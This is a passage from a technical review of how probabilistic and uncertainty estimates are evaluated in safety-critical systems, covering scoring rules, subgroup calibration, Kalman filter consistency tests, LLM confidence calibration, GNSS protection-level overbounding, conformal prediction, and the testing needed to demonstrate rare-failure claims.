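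The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, and it penalizes false certainty much more than the Brier score does. If an accident happens, and the model had given it a probability of 1 in 1,000, the Brier score for that case is 0.998 and the logarithmic score is 6.9. If the model had given it 1 in 10,000, the Brier score would be only slightly higher, at 0.9998, but the logarithmic score would be 9.2. The logarithmic score would be infinite if the model had given a probability of zero.

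Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns that a low Brier score does not prove good calibration and that even a perfect model does not normally score zero, because of the *q*(1 − *q*) term. In the single-detector network, correct probabilities score 0.0069, while a program that always outputs "no leak" scores 0.0100. Both scores look excellent because leaks are rare. Hoessly recommends comparing scores only within the same population.

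One of his examples is particularly relevant to safety. If an event has a 10% chance, a model that gives it 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.1000, and one that gives it 25% has 0.1125. The model that rules the event out scores better because 0 is closer to 0.10 than 0.25 is. The Brier score is still proper, since a forecast of 10% would score better than both, but it penalizes an underestimate and an overestimate of the same size equally.

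### A calibrated average can hide a dangerous group

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.10 to each of 10,000 cases, and the event happens in exactly 1,000 of them. The point lies on the diagonal of a reliability diagram and the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though the cases are of two kinds.

| Cases | Number | Stated probability | Events | Event rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
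| Ordinary | 9,000 | 0.10 | 720 | 8% |
| Hazardous | 1,000 | 0.10 | 280 | 28% |
| All | 10,000 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 10% |

Operators who act when the probability reaches 0.20 should act on every hazardous case, but with this model they act on none. The model slightly overestimates the probability for ordinary cases, which exactly cancels its large underestimate for hazardous ones.

The Brier score, which is a proper score, is only slightly worse for this model (0.0900) than for one that gives each group its correct rate (0.0864). A tester who saw only the 0.0900 would have no reason to suspect a problem.

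Adjusting the model's output cannot solve the problem, because all 10,000 cases have the same output and any adjustment would change them all equally. The model needs an input that distinguishes the two groups, but somebody first has to discover that the groups exist, usually by drawing a separate calibration plot for each. Van Calster and colleagues did this for ADNEX with women before and after menopause.

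For a safety-critical model, the hazard analysis is the best source of groups to test. At the gas plant, the testers would therefore make separate plots for checks with steam in the air, checks during maintenance, and checks with two alarms. They should choose the groups before they look at the results, because about one in 20 well-calibrated groups will fail a test at the 95% level by chance.

They also need enough events in each group. Van Calster and colleagues cite early advice to have at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome category. Collecting 100 events would take about 360 cases in the table's hazardous group, but a million in a group with one event per 10,000 cases.

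### Consistency tests for state estimators

A state estimator such as a Kalman filter produces an estimate and a covariance, which describes the expected size of the estimate's errors in each direction and how they vary together. Engineers need to check both. *An EKF-SLAM algorithm with consistency properties* (2015) points out that the usual measure, root-mean-square error, does not take the filter's reported uncertainty into account. A filter with errors of 40 metres gets the same score whether its covariance implies errors of 40 metres or 4.

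The standard check is the normalised estimation error squared, or NEES:

$$\epsilon=\mathbf{e}^{T}\mathbf{P}^{-1}\mathbf{e}$$

where **e** is the actual error and **P** is the covariance that the filter claims. With one quantity, this is just the squared error divided by the claimed variance. If the claims are right and the errors follow a normal distribution, NEES has a chi-squared distribution, and its average equals the number of quantities in the estimate.

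A single run varies too much to judge a filter, so engineers average the result over many simulated runs, as *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) recommends. For a position in two dimensions and 50 independent runs, a well-calibrated filter's average should be between 1.48 and 2.59 in 95% of tests. If a filter reports a standard deviation of 30 metres in each direction but the true value is 40 metres, the expected average is 2 × (40/30)², or about 3.6, and the filter will almost certainly fail.

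*Weak in the NEES?* (2018) calls a filter overconfident if its result is above the upper limit. Such a filter tends to give new measurements too little weight, and a collision-avoidance system that relies on it may treat a narrow gap as safe. A result below the lower limit means the filter is too cautious, which can cause needless alerts. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) therefore tests for errors in both directions.

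Computing NEES requires the true state, which engineers know only in simulation or when they have a more accurate reference instrument. For other situations, *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) describes the normalised innovation squared (NIS), which needs only the measurements because it compares each new one with the filter's prediction of it. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) describes a version that averages NIS over time, which makes it usable during operation.

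NIS can miss a steady sensor error. If an altimeter always reads 100 feet too high, the filter predicts each reading from earlier ones with the same error, so its predictions match the new readings. NEES compares the filter's estimate with a reference, and would expose the fault if the reference did not come from the same altimeter.

A filter that is overconfident in turns and too cautious in straight flight might still pass a test that averages over the whole flight. Engineers can test each phase separately, just as they would plot calibration separately for each group of patients.

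### Neural networks and language models

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of that time were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. They also found that temperature scaling, a very simple correction, worked surprisingly well on most of their data sets. The developer divides the network's raw scores by a single number, chosen on held-out data, before turning them into probabilities. This changes the probabilities but not which answer is most likely. In a two-way choice, for example, a score difference of 3 gives a probability of 95%, and dividing the scores by 2 lowers that to 82%.

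The finding of poor calibration did not hold for every later design. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues reported in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated, especially those that did not use convolutions (filters that scan an image for local patterns). Their calibration also deteriorated less under distribution shift than that of earlier models. Because calibration seems to depend so much on a network's design, developers have to measure it for their own network instead of assuming it from either paper.

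Calibration is more complicated to test in large language models because their confidence can be measured in several ways. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the probabilities a model computes for its words, the confidence it states when asked, and signs such as hedging or refusing to answer. One of these can be well calibrated while another is not, so good calibration of word probabilities does not justify trusting a stated confidence of 80%.

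The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was too high on average, especially on hard tasks, but too low on the easiest ones. The confidence that small models state can be almost useless. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, gave close to the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

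*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question three times and stated the probability that each answer was right. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that no model could look up or work out. Guessing at random and stating 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103. Five models did worse than guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

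These scores depend on both accuracy and calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. Varying its confidence improved its score by 0.040, to 0.103. A human volunteer answered only 70.5% correctly, which would give 0.208 with a constant confidence of 70.5%, but scored 0.105. The volunteer was therefore much better at telling which answers were likely to be wrong, though the overall scores are almost equal. This result comes from only one person, who had internet access and a minute for each question.

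*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models' stated confidence changed when the researchers rephrased the request, although larger models were steadier. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier evaluations as showing that wording has large effects and that no way of asking is always best. A developer who wants to use a stated probability in a safety-critical system should therefore test the exact model version and wording on cases from the intended use, and test again when either changes.

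### Calibration near the threshold and the cost of errors

An average over all cases gives most weight to the easy ones. Suppose the network assumes a false-alarm rate of 2% for the gas detector, but the true rate is 3%. After an alarm, the network then gives a probability of 0.32 instead of 0.24, and the plant wrongly shuts down. The ECE over all checks is only 0.003, because 96% of checks produce no alarm and the network's probabilities for those are almost exactly right.

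The tester should therefore look at the cases near the threshold, which here are the checks with an alarm. This takes far more data. To show with 95% confidence that a true leak rate of 0.324 is above 0.30, the plant would need about 1,400 alarms, or more than five years of hourly checks.

Costs matter as much as frequencies. Doctors often use ADNEX with a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Net benefit builds this exchange rate into the evaluation. For a threshold *t*, with TP true positives and FP false positives among *n* cases,

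$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{TP}{n}-\frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

At a 10% risk threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 women with cancer, missed 20, and flagged 164 whose tumours were benign. Its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894)/9, or about 0.44, compared with about 0.43 for giving everyone advanced surgery. The gain is smaller than one might expect from an AUC of 0.91. ADNEX spared 296 women needless advanced surgery, which is worth about 33 treated cancers if nine needless operations count as much as one treated cancer, but it missed 20 cancers, so the net gain was about 13.

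Net benefit can also show that a model with a high AUC does harm. The two-detector network without steam has an AUC of 0.992 and triggers an evacuation after every double alarm. The evacuation threshold of 0.90 implies that a needless evacuation is nine times as bad as a justified one is good, which might suit a plant where evacuating is itself dangerous. In 10,000 checks there are 90 justified evacuations and 99 needless ones, so the net benefit is (90 − 99 × 9)/10,000, or −0.08, compared with zero for never evacuating.

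Measures that ignore the relative harm of different errors can get worse when a model improves. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's probabilities, all the strictly proper scores improved, but accuracy at the 10% threshold fell. This happened because the corrected model flagged more women, and accuracy counts a needless operation and a missed cancer as equal errors.

### The dispute over which measures to report

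In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) argue that the score can favour the wrong test. In their example, 20% of patients have a disease that is fatal if missed but easy to treat. Treating patients whose risk is above a threshold of 5% implies that a missed case is 19 times as bad as a needless treatment.

| Choice | Sensitivity | Specificity | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% (higher is better) |
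|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific test | 50% | 95% | 0.140 | 0.098 |
| Sensitive test | 95% | 50% | 0.410 | 0.169 |
| Treat everyone | 100% | 0% | 0.800 | 0.158 |
| Treat no one | 0% | 100% | 0.200 | 0 |

Specificity is the share of healthy patients that a test correctly identifies as healthy. The Brier score is better for the more specific test, even though that test misses half the sick patients, and it is far better for treating no one than for treating everyone. This comparison is slightly unfair because it scores each yes-or-no result as a probability of 1 or 0. But when Assel and colleagues instead used the correct probability of disease given each result, the more specific test still had the better (lower) score, 0.117 against 0.139.

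Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, accept much of this criticism but keep the Brier score. They use an older result that the score amounts to an average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1, weighted equally. The score performs badly in the example because most of those thresholds make no sense for a fatal disease. They propose averaging only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%. The logarithmic score gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which suits hazards where one kind of error is far worse than the other.

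Most researchers use neither kind of measure. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences, and AUC was the most common at the third, which focused on health. Fewer than 15% of the papers used the Brier score.

Some researchers consider the AUC misleading for rare events and prefer measures based on precision, the share of flagged cases that are real. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, because such measures ignore the cases that a model correctly leaves unflagged. They warn particularly against the popular F1 score, which combines precision with sensitivity. In *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, Assel and Vickers (2025) found that F1 gave a higher score to a more specific test in a cancer example where sensitivity mattered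 more.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting the AUC, a smoothed calibration plot, net benefit over a range of thresholds, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for cases with and without the event. The journal version of this guidance is *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). Andrew Vickers, who helped introduce net benefit, co-wrote the guidance and both critiques, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among three independent groups.

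Still, net benefit is a strong choice when a safety-critical system has one known threshold, because it measures the decisions the system will make. But it ignores everything else about the probabilities. For example, the two-detector networks with and without steam have the same net benefit at the shutdown threshold, whereas a calibration plot for double alarms would show the error.

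## Error bounds made deliberately cautious

Calibration tests treat overestimated and underestimated probabilities as equally wrong. In safety engineering, one error usually does more harm than the other, so engineers often replace their best estimate with one that should err on the safe side. *A New Look at Bounding Integrity Risk* argues that, because every model of measurement errors in satellite navigation is uncertain, engineers should choose one whose computed risk is never below the true risk. Conservative Bayesian inference applies the same idea to failure rates.

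### Protection levels for aircraft landing

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from measured distances to several satellites. Each measurement is slightly wrong, so the position is too. The receiver cannot observe its own error, so it computes a protection level, a distance that the error should almost never exceed. If the protection level is above the alert limit, the largest error allowed for a given type of landing approach, the pilot cannot use that type of approach.

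Integrity risk is the probability that the true position stays outside the protection level for longer than a set time. According to Trilles, Maliet and colleagues, in *Working Papers*, international standards for precision approaches limit it to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, where an approach lasts 150 seconds and the set time is 6 seconds.

Two systems that support such approaches are the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) in North America and EGNOS in Europe. They broadcast corrections to the satellite signals, along with standard deviations for the errors that remain. As GPS World describes, each aircraft uses these to compute its own protection levels. For height, the formula is

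$$\text{VPL}=K\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2\sigma_i^2}$$

Here *σᵢ* is the standard deviation of the error in distance *i*, *sᵢ* is how strongly that error affects the computed height, and *K* depends on the permitted risk. For normally distributed errors and a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷, *K* is about 5.2. If the height error has a standard deviation of 4 metres, the vertical protection level is 20.8 metres. That is below the 35-metre limit for LPV-200, an approach in which the pilot can follow the guidance down to 200 feet. A standard deviation of 7 metres gives a protection level of 36.4 metres, which is too high for LPV-200 but within the 50-metre limit for an ordinary LPV approach.

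Slightly underestimating the standard deviation has much worse consequences than slightly overestimating it. If the true value were 5 metres instead of 4, the error would exceed 20.8 metres about 160 times as often as permitted. If it were 3 metres, the bound would only be wider than necessary.

### Overbounding

Real distance errors are not normally distributed, and large ones are more common than a normal distribution predicts. Overbounding replaces the measured distribution with a simpler one that has heavier tails, usually a normal distribution with an inflated standard deviation. If *F*(*x*) is the probability of an error at or below *x*, then *O* overbounds *Y* when

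$$F_O(x)\ge F_Y(x)\ \text{ for } x<0,\qquad F_O(x)\le F_Y(x)\ \text{ for } x\ge 0$$

Checking only the far tail of each error does not guarantee a safe bound on their sum. Suppose the permitted risk is 1 in 1,000, so that *K* is 3.29, and two distances are each wrong by exactly 3 metres, in either direction with equal probability. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre gives a bound of 3.29 metres, which neither error ever exceeds. The formula gives a bound of 3.29 × √2, or about 4.65 metres, for the sum of the two errors. But half the time the errors have the same sign and add up to 6 metres, so the true risk of exceeding the bound is 1 in 2. Overbounding would have rejected this normal distribution, because the distribution gives errors beyond 2 metres a probability of only about 5%, when in fact every error is that large.

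In 2000, DeCleene showed when overbounds survive addition. The errors must be independent, and each error and its overbound must have a distribution that is symmetric about zero with a single peak. The proof replaces one error at a time. If *X* is an error that stays and *Y* is one that the engineer replaces with its overbound *O*, then

$$F_{X+O}(z)-F_{X+Y}(z)=\int_0^\infty\big[f_X(z+y)-f_X(z-y)\big]\big[F_Y(y)-F_O(y)\big]\,dy$$

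where *f_X* is the probability density of *X*. Take a negative *z*. The first bracket cannot be negative, because *z* + *y* is at least as close to the peak at zero as *z* − *y* is. The second cannot be negative either, by the definition of an overbound. The sum that contains *O* therefore has at least as much probability below *z*, and symmetry gives the same result for large positive errors.

Real errors often break these conditions, for example because reflected signals add a bias. *Wide-Sense CDF Overbounding for GNSS Integrity* (Maliet, Mimouni and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that drop some of the conditions and proposes a new method.

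| Method | Conditions on each error | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Original overbound | Independent, symmetric about zero, one peak | Biased or lopsided errors do not qualify |
| Paired overbound, with separate bounds on the left and right | Independent | Normal distributions often need large offsets, which widen the bound |
| Two-step overbound, which fits an intermediate symmetric pair first | Independent | The fitting is complex, and users cannot easily check the result |
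| Wide-sense overbound | Independent | The protection level grows with the number of error sources |

For *K* = 5, the wide-sense method multiplies the protection level by 1.14 with ten error sources and by 1.84 with 100.

All four methods require errors to be independent. *A New Look at Bounding Integrity Risk* accepts this assumption for a position computed from one moment's measurements. The assumption is harder to defend for a Kalman filter, because an error can persist from one measurement to the next.

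No record is long enough to show the far tail of the error distribution. One solution is to bound only the part of the distribution that the data cover and assume the worst about the rest. The probability left in the unknown tails, summed over all the error sources, must then be less than the integrity risk, or the protection level becomes infinite. With ten sources, each tail must have a probability below 2 × 10⁻⁸, and an error that rare occurs on average once in 50 million independent measurements. Trilles and colleagues write that engineers rarely use this method and often assume instead that the overbound holds indefinitely far into the tail.

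### Checking the bounds against recorded data

Engineers can check protection levels at antennas whose exact positions they know. The FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026) does this for WAAS at 41 sites from October to December 2025. For the largest error at each site, it divides the protection level by the error. The lowest ratio was 2.968, at Puerto Vallarta in Mexico. No error exceeded its protection level for long enough to count as hazardous, and none has done so since WAAS became available to the public in August 2000.

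The European results are similar. In ESSP's *EGNOS Monthly Performance Report June 2026* (2026), the error stayed below 0.33 of the protection level horizontally and 0.32 vertically at every site.

A single quarter without a hazardous event is weak evidence that a system meets a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁷. Each site recorded the equivalent of about 53,000 approaches, or 2.2 million across all 41, in which a system at the limit would be expected to have 0.4 events. The 25-year record is much stronger evidence, because a system at the limit would have had about one event at every site that operated throughout. The true risk therefore seems to be below the limit, at least in the conditions that those years included.

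Researchers are adapting these checks to neural networks. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and Carneiro (2025) trained a network to locate points on a runway in camera images, estimate the uncertainty of each location, and estimate the aircraft's position from the points. So that the system can reject faulty outputs during flight, they adapted a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty signal when it disagrees with the others.

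### Split conformal prediction

Overbounding requires some knowledge of the shape of the errors, which developers of neural networks seldom have. Conformal prediction does without it. The method turns the output of any model into a set or range of answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, called the coverage. The split version works as follows:

1. Train the model, and set aside *n* calibration cases that played no part in the training.
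2. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits the model's output. For a predicted distance, this can be the absolute error. For a classifier, it can be 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the answer.
3. Compute the score of the true answer for each calibration case, and sort the scores.
4. For a permitted error rate α, take the *k*-th smallest score as the cut-off, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
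5. For a new case, include every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With 1,000 calibration cases and an error rate of 5%, the cut-off is the 951st smallest score, because 1,001 × 0.95 = 950.95, which is rounded up. If that score is an error of 12 metres, the range for a new case is the predicted distance plus or minus 12 metres.

The guarantee is

$$P\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

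where *C*(*X*) is the set for input *X* and *Y* is the true answer. It assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, and its chance of being among the lowest 951 is 951/1,001, or just over 95%. The model can be poor without breaking the guarantee, though its sets will be large. Distribution shift does break it, because the new case no longer resembles the old ones.

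The 95% coverage is an average over both calibration sets and new cases. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives the distribution of coverage for one fixed calibration set. Here that distribution is Beta(951, 50), so about 95% of calibration sets give coverage between 93.6% and 96.3%, and nearly half give less than 95%.

Low error rates need far more data. The cut-off is finite only if *k* is no greater than *n*, which requires *n* ≥ 1/α − 1. For an error rate of 1 in 10,000, that is at least 9,999 cases. With fewer cases, the set must include every possible answer. In *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), which predicts where moving objects will be so that a robot can avoid them, an infinite cut-off makes the predicted region the whole plane. With exactly 9,999 cases, the cut-off is the largest score, and about one calibration set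 in 20 still gives a true error rate above 3 in 10,000. Matching the 2 × 10⁻⁷ of an aircraft approach would take nearly 5 million cases.

At less demanding error rates, the method has produced useful results on railways. *CVCM Track Circuits Pre-emptive Failure Diagnostics for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) describes a neural network that diagnoses developing faults in track circuits, the electrical circuits that detect trains. The sets reached 99% coverage for all ten types of fault and contained 1.06 labels on average. The paper concludes that when a set contains a single label, that label is 99% likely to be right. Coverage does not imply this in general, but it is nearly true here. If no set is empty, at least 94% of them have one label, and at most about 1.1% of those are wrong.

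In aviation, *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to networks that find the runway in aerial images. The method enlarges the predicted box by a margin that depends on the risk level the user chooses. The paper also proposes a score that combines detection performance with the conformal guarantee.

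### Coverage of the dangerous cases

The main objection to conformal prediction is that its sets can have good average coverage but miss the cases that matter. This happens in the single-detector gas-leak network if its developers calibrate it on 1,000 ordinary checks, allowing a 5% error rate. In about 970 of these checks, there is no leak and the detector is silent, so the true answer has a score of 0.0005, which becomes the cut-off. When the detector is silent, the set contains only "no leak". When it sounds, both answers score above the cut-off and the set is empty. The sets contain the true answer in 97% of checks, more than the promised 95%, but never when there is a leak.

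One solution is to calibrate on the dangerous cases separately. If the developers collect 99 leaks and allow an error rate of 10% for them, the 90th smallest score sets the cut-off for including "leak". That score is almost always 0.68, the score of a leak that the detector caught, so the set includes "leak" whenever the alarm sounds, which covers 95% of leaks. At an error rate of 1%, the largest of the 99 scores sets the cut-off, and it almost certainly comes from a leak that the detector missed. Every set then includes "leak". The guarantee still holds, but the detector misses too many leaks for its silence to rule one out at this error rate.

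Leaks are rare, so collecting 99 of them takes about 9,900 checks. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) addresses this shortage with full conformal prediction, which needs no separate calibration set. Around a few states that people have labelled unsafe, the method marks a warning region that covers a chosen share of unsafe states. A better measure of similarity between states makes the region smaller and causes fewer false alarms.

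When inputs are continuous, no method can guarantee coverage for every possible input from finite data without further assumptions or uselessly large prediction sets. Developers have to settle for coverage within groups of inputs, such as night landings or wet runways.

Conformal risk control limits the average harm instead of the rate of misses. The developer defines a loss between 0 and *B* that can only fall as a safety margin λ grows, and chooses the smallest margin for which

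$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where *R̂* is the average loss on the calibration cases. For a runway detector, the loss could be the share of the runway outside the box. With 999 images and a permitted average loss of 1%, the loss on the calibration images has to be no more than about 0.9%. Earlier work cited in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) applied risk control to railway signals.

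A developer can give dangerous mistakes a larger loss, but the result is still an average, so missing one runway completely counts the same as missing 1% of each of 100 runways. Risk control also needs a lot of data. With a maximum loss of 1 and a limit of 1 in 10,000, the second term alone requires 9,999 cases.

A guarantee is also limited to what the developers calibrated. *Predictive Semantic Safety* notes that its guarantee applies to a fixed list of objects and times. The guarantee does not cover the moments between those times or show that the robot can get out of the way.

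### Uncertainty wrappers

Fraunhofer IESE, a German software-engineering institute, developed the uncertainty wrapper, which attaches a cautious failure probability to each output of an existing model. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes its two main parts. One estimates whether the model is working in the conditions it was made for. The other is a decision tree that groups inputs by factors that affect accuracy, such as rain or darkness for a camera. The developers build the tree from one dataset, then count the model's errors in each group using a second, representative dataset. The wrapper reports an upper limit on each group's error rate, at a chosen confidence level, rather than the observed rate.

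Suppose a camera system misreads 10 of 1,000 road signs in daylight and 1 of 100 in heavy rain. Both observed error rates are 1%, but at 99.9% confidence the upper limits are 2.4% for daylight and 8.9% for rain, because there is less data for rain. The confidence level applies to each group separately, so in a tree with 50 groups, the chance that at least one limit is too low could be as high as 5%.

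Trees also create sudden jumps in the stated failure probability. If slightly heavier drizzle moves an image from the first group to the second, the probability almost quadruples, and a car might brake unnecessarily. The 2022 study examines ways to soften the boundaries between groups.

To test the wrappers, *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) divides the Brier score into three terms:

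$$\text{Brier score}=\text{variance}-\text{resolution}+\text{unreliability}$$

The variance depends only on how often the underlying model is wrong, so no wrapper can change it. Resolution measures how well the estimates separate risky outputs from safe ones, and unreliability measures how far the estimates are from the observed error rates. Overconfidence is the part of unreliability that comes from understating the error rate, and the test reports it separately. Stating an error rate of 2.4% for the daylight signs when the true rate is 1% adds about 0.0002 to that group's score, but none of it is overconfidence.

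*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applies the wrapper to flow cytometry, a laboratory technique for analysing cells. The wrapper estimates the uncertainty in each result so that users can decide whether to rely on that result.

### The cost of caution

In normal conditions, the caution built into WAAS reduces availability only slightly. In the last quarter of 2025, LPV-200 was available between 99.46% and 100% of the time at sites in the contiguous United States, and at least 98.93% of the time in Alaska.

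The loss of service was much greater during the solar storm of May 2024, which disturbed the upper atmosphere that satellite signals pass through. Wanner (2024) reports in *DR 158* that the system's storm detector tripped on 10 May and removed vertical guidance across the whole service area. Coverage for LPV approaches fell from nearly 100% on 9 May to zero on 11 May, according to the FAA (2024). Slides from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, put the disruption at more than 16 hours. They also describe an aircraft at Thompson, Manitoba, that lost vertical guidance on 12 May after beginning its approach, and two more that reported similar problems within 15 minutes.

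Losing guidance during an approach is itself a hazard, so a cautious system needs a safe alternative. WAAS horizontal guidance continued throughout the storm. The FAA also bars pilots who rely on WAAS from planning on vertical guidance at their alternate airport, partly because such storms can remove it everywhere at once.

Satellite positioning is harder in cities than under open sky because buildings block and reflect the signals. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026) tested a system that combines satellite signals with motion sensors. Allowing for satellite faults and small biases raised the average horizontal protection level by only 5.5%, but cut horizontal availability from 92.98% to 87.72%. Many of the protection levels must have been just below the alert limit, where a small increase makes the position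 unusable. The test had only 1,311 time steps, so it is better evidence of how the added caution affects protection levels and availability than of whether the bounds hold at very low risks.

Better mathematics can recover some of the loss. A normal overbound must be very wide to cover heavy tails, which makes it needlessly wide in the middle. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-Tailed GNSS Measurement Errors*, use a Cauchy distribution, which has a sharper peak, for the middle and a normal one for the tails. On simulated symmetric errors, this cut the average vertical protection level by 15%. On real, asymmetric errors, the level was 47% lower than with the two-step method and 21% lower than with a non-normal method. *Learning Context-conditioned Gaussian Overbounds for Convolution-Based Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) learns a different bound for each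 context, so that the bounds for good conditions don't have to include the margin needed for bad ones.

An error bound can become more cautious than anyone intended. If four teams in turn each add 20% to a bound, the final bound is 2.07 times the original. If each team records the best estimate alongside its margin, the last team can see how much caution the bound already contains.

The safe direction can also depend on the decision. If the gas plant shuts down at a leak probability of 0.30 and evacuates at 0.90, raising the estimate is cautious for the shutdown but can be reckless for the evacuation, if evacuating is dangerous. The plant can avoid this by keeping a range for the probability and comparing its upper end with the shutdown threshold and its lower end with the evacuation threshold. With the range of 0.14 to 0.66 calculated earlier for a single alarm, it would shut down but not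 evacuate. If the true probability were 0.14, about six in seven of those shutdowns would be needless.

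## Evidence about rare failures

When the permitted risk is very small, there is too little data for overbounding, conformal prediction, or any attempt to show that a whole system rarely fails. Engineers can supplement the data with what they already have reason to believe about the system, or simulate conditions in which failures are more common, but both approaches rely on assumptions that need their own evidence.

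### How much failure-free testing a claim needs

Suppose a shutdown system has a probability *p* of failing on each demand, where a demand is an occasion on which it has to act, such as a gas leak. If the demands are independent, the system passes *n* of them in a row with probability (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. To claim with 95% confidence that *p* is below a limit, testers need enough demands that a system exactly at the limit would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

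$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05,\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

For a limit of 1 in 10,000, this gives 29,956 demands. If the gas plant has a leak at one in every 100 hourly checks, waiting for that many real leaks would take about 340 years, so the testers would have to release test gas instead.

One failure during the tests raises the requirement to about 47,000 demands, and two raise it to about 63,000. These figures assume that the engineers do not change the system. Repairing the fault changes it, and a bad repair can do more harm than the original fault, so cautious testers restart the count from zero after a repair.

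For a system that runs continuously, the claim is about a failure rate λ per hour. The chance of surviving *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*), so testers need about 3/λ hours without a failure. A rate of one in a billion per hour requires 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once cuts this to about 342 years, because the copies share the same design faults and their hours can be added together.

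Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite one in a billion per hour as the limit for catastrophic failures in airliners. They don't consider this too strict, because it still allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

### The 1993 arguments about extreme reliability

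Software does not wear out. A program is either right or wrong for a given input, and its failures look random only because the inputs arrive at random. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) use this randomness of inputs to justify treating software failures statistically, then show how much testing this approach requires. Littlewood and Strigini independently reached the same conclusion.

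Littlewood and Strigini start with a Bayesian calculation. If *T* is the time to the next failure and a program has run for *t*₀ hours without one, then

$$P(T>t)=\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a$$

where *a* and *b* describe what the observer believed beforehand. With *a* = 1, the observer's median time to failure before the test is *b*, and afterwards it is *b* + *t*₀. An observer with no prior knowledge has a *b* of zero, so after 1,000 good hours there is an even chance that the program will fail within the next 1,000. Anyone who wants a median of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test has to begin with a median of 999,000. The test has contributed almost nothing.

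Developers can fix faults as they find them and extrapolate the improvement in reliability, but the returns diminish. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated mean time to failure grew by a factor of 3.6, while the total testing time grew by a factor of nearly 12. Faults that often cause failures are found and fixed first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

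Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement in six experimental programs to estimate what it would take to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, at ten inputs a second. In one program, the failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six versions. At that pace, developers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the trends continue far beyond the data.

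Systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly are an exception. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate an expected test time of only 1.3 years for the same target. They doubt that many real-time systems qualify, because slower systems usually need longer for each calculation, and someone also has to decide whether each answer is right.

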